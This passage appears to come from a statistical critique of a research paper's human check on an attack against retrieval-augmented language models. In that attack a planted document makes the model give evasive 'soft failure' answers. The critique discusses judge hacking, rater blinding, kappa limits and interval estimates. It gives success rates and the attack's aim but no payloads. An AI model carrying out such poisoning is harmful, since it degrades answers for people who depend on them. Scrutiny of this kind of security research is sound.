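Some evidence suggests that the problem can be small. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a jailbreak experiment in which a program picks the most promising of many responses before a judge scores it. The success rate was only modestly higher when the judge also picked the response than when a separate scoring model did. However, the two models had similar training and may have shared many of their mistakes, so the comparison could understate the effect.

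In one setup, Zhang and colleagues also had other models score the attack's results on Natural Questions. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 90.9% with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, 89.4% with Qwen3-235B, 83.7% with Llama-3-70B and 80.8% with the larger GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge that guided the attack, gave the highest figure, as judge hacking would predict, but Qwen's was nearly as high. Part of the gap between the two GPT models comes from how they classified failures, since GPT-4.1 counted 4.7% of the answers as outright refusals and GPT-4.1 mini only 0.7%.

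The result was not very stable even with the same judge. The paper's earlier figure for this setup was 96.7%, nearly 6 points above the 90.9% in the comparison of judges. The researchers say they ran the comparison independently, so its values may differ. An attack that succeeds 81% of the time is still highly effective, so the choice of judge affects the size of the result more than the conclusion. But language models can make the same mistakes as each other, and only the human check could show whether people also found these answers unhelpful.

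### What did the blinding hide?

The paper explains "double-blind" as meaning that the raters were "unaware of the attack status of each document". It names no second blinded party. This could be the judge, because the formula for its score uses only the question and the answer, but the researchers do not say so.

The word "document" is also puzzling, because the raters scored answers. The paper doesn't report whether they saw the retrieved documents too, which could have revealed the planted one. It also doesn't report whether they had the correct answers, which they would have needed to apply the top of the scale properly.

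A larger uncertainty is whether the samples included any clean answers, without which there was no attack status to hide. The researchers kept a question only if the judge had given its clean answer a score of at least 4, so clean answers should fall outside the soft-failure band. But the judge put 47 of the 50 Natural Questions items inside the band, so at most three could be clean answers. By the same reasoning, FiQA could include at most two clean answers, and HotpotQA at most three, since two of its five items outside the band were refusals.

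Nearly all of the reported items, and perhaps all of them, were therefore attacked. The raters may also have scored clean answers that are not in the table, in which case the blinding could have worked as intended. If they saw only the reported items, a rater who assumed that every item was attacked would have been right at least 94% of the time.

The raters could also have inferred the hypothesis from the scale, because "soft failure" is the paper's name for the effect the attack is meant to produce. They may already have known it, since the ethics statement describes their participation as voluntary and "peer-collaborative", which suggests they were close to the research team. The paper reports no test of whether they could guess the attack status.

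### Working backwards from the averages

The raters' individual labels are not in the paper, but the averages and spreads are precise enough to reconstruct some of them. This requires assuming that each rater scored all 50 items, that the success rate is the average of the four raters' separate rates, and that the figure after "±" is the standard deviation between raters.

On FiQA, an average of 94.5% means that 189 of the 200 ratings were inside the band and 11 were outside. Only one way of dividing those 11 among four people gives a standard deviation of 4.97 points:

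| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items outside the band | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate | 86% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The same method gives 3, 2, 1 and 1 for Natural Questions. Both results match the published figures if the researchers truncated decimals instead of rounding, which supports the assumptions.

One FiQA rater evidently applied a different standard from the others. FiQA's questions are about financial advice, where caution can be part of a good answer, so this rater may have found some of the hedging useful. With a single rater, the result for the same answers could have been anywhere from 86% to 98%.

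These counts also limit how high kappa can be. The raters would agree most closely if the items they put outside the band overlapped as much as possible. All four would then put one particular item outside, the first two raters would share a second, and the first rater would be alone on five more. The other 43 items would be unanimous. Two raters chosen at random would agree on an item

(44 × 1 + 1 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/2) ÷ 50 = 93.7%

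of the time. Since 5.5% of all the ratings were outside the band, chance agreement is 0.055² + 0.945², or 89.6%, and so

highest possible kappa = (0.937 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.39

If the assumptions hold, the 0.84 the paper reports can't describe agreement about whether each of the 50 answers was a soft failure. Using all five bands of the scale would raise the limit only to about 0.40. For Natural Questions, the limit for the in-or-out label is about 0.65, also below the reported 0.81. The limits are low because so few items fall outside the band, so they aren't evidence that the raters were careless.

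The reported kappas must therefore measure something else, which the paper does not specify. They might measure agreement on exact scores, although raters would then have had to give identical scores to most of the answers. They might also come from a larger pool of answers. If the raters had also scored 50 clean FiQA answers and put all of them outside the band, the limit would rise to about 0.94 and a kappa of 0.84 would be possible. This explanation would be the most favorable to the researchers, because there would then have been an attack status to hide.

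HotpotQA has a smaller problem. The average across four raters with 50 items each must be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, so the reported 91.8% is impossible. The reported spread of 1.73 would fit an average of 91.0%, which suggests a typo, though missing ratings could also explain the error.

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced this kind of check for averages of whole-number data. The *GRIM* function in scrutiny, a software package for checking published statistics, also applies it to percentages. Around half of the 71 psychology articles that could be checked in *The GRIM Test* contained at least one impossible average. An error like this is therefore common and is only weak evidence about the quality of the rest of a study.

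### How much the check supports

The check supports the claim that the attack usually works. Suppose the raters recognised every evasive answer but, favouring the attacker, also labelled some informative answers as evasive. They would have had to mislabel 93% of the informative answers to turn a true success rate of 50% into the 96.5% they reported for Natural Questions. Neither a hint in the scale nor a guess about the attack status seems likely to cause that much error, so the attack probably did not succeed only by misleading GPT-4.1 mini.

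The exact rate is less certain, since a suitable 95% interval for 47 successes in 50 answers runs from about 84% to 98%. The usual normal approximation would give 87% to 101%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that approximation because it assumes many independent samples. Having four raters adds little certainty because they all scored the same 50 answers.

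The evidence that the judge and the raters agreed about individual answers is also limited. Their totals are similar, but the three Natural Questions items the judge put outside the band may not be the ones the raters put there. The correlations are better evidence, but a few unusual answers can strongly influence them. Suppose the judge and a rater both give a 5 to the same three answers, on which the attack failed completely. They score the other 47 around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and no relation between their scores on those answers. Their correlation across all 50 would still be about 0.73, not far below the 0.78 in the paper.

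The check provides the least evidence on how often the judge mistakes a useful answer for a soft failure. Lee and colleagues estimate this rate from the answers that people label negative, and each rater labeled only one to three answers negative for Natural Questions. The small sample matters little for the new attack's success rate, because the attack nearly always works and so leaves few useful answers to misjudge.

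With one of the models tested on Natural Questions, the new attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 39% and 65% for two earlier attacks adapted to the same goal. The human check probably included only the new attack's answers, since no other attack exceeded 83% on Natural Questions or 73% on HotpotQA in any setup. If GPT-4.1 mini detects evasive answers more readily when they come from an attack tuned to its own scores, the reported lead is too large. The other judges' scores can't resolve this, because the paper reports them only for the new attack.

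### What two sentences and 50 clean answers would have added

*SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate computers, describes its human check in a few sentences that answer most of these questions. The researchers drew 100 records of agent runs at random within groups, without regard to the outcome. The raters saw the task, the log, the final response and any files the agent had produced, but not the original labels or the judge's verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 96 runs, and in the other four the judge reported a success that the raters did not.

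The paper's interpretation of those four errors is weaker than its description of them. The paper treats a p-value of 0.125 as no evidence of a systematic difference between the judge and the raters. But with only four disagreements, 0.125 is the lowest p-value the test can give, even when all four go in the same direction. Readers can work this out because the paper reports the number and direction of the errors.

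Zhang and colleagues could have resolved most of the doubts about their check by including two sentences like these: "For each dataset, the raters scored 50 attacked and 50 clean answers in random order, seeing only the question, the correct answer and the response. The judge was also blind to attack status, and kappa measures agreement on whether an answer scored between 2.0 and 3.5."

If the raters saw no clean answers, adding 50 per dataset would have taken fairly little work. The researchers had already generated clean answers to choose their questions, so the main extra work would have been another 600 ratings. They could have kept the number of ratings the same by using 25 attacked and 25 clean answers per dataset, but the intervals would have been wider.

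Including clean answers would have shown how often the raters find a soft failure without an attack. If they had called none of 50 clean answers soft failures, the 95% interval for that rate would run from 0% to about 7%, and the contrast with 96.5% would be hard to dispute. If they had called 15 of them soft failures, a good part of the apparent effect might come from a strict scale or from the system's ordinary hedging. The judge's scores can't rule this out, because the researchers used them to select questions with good clean answers. Some of those answers may have received a 4 by luck, and blinded raters might have scored them lower.
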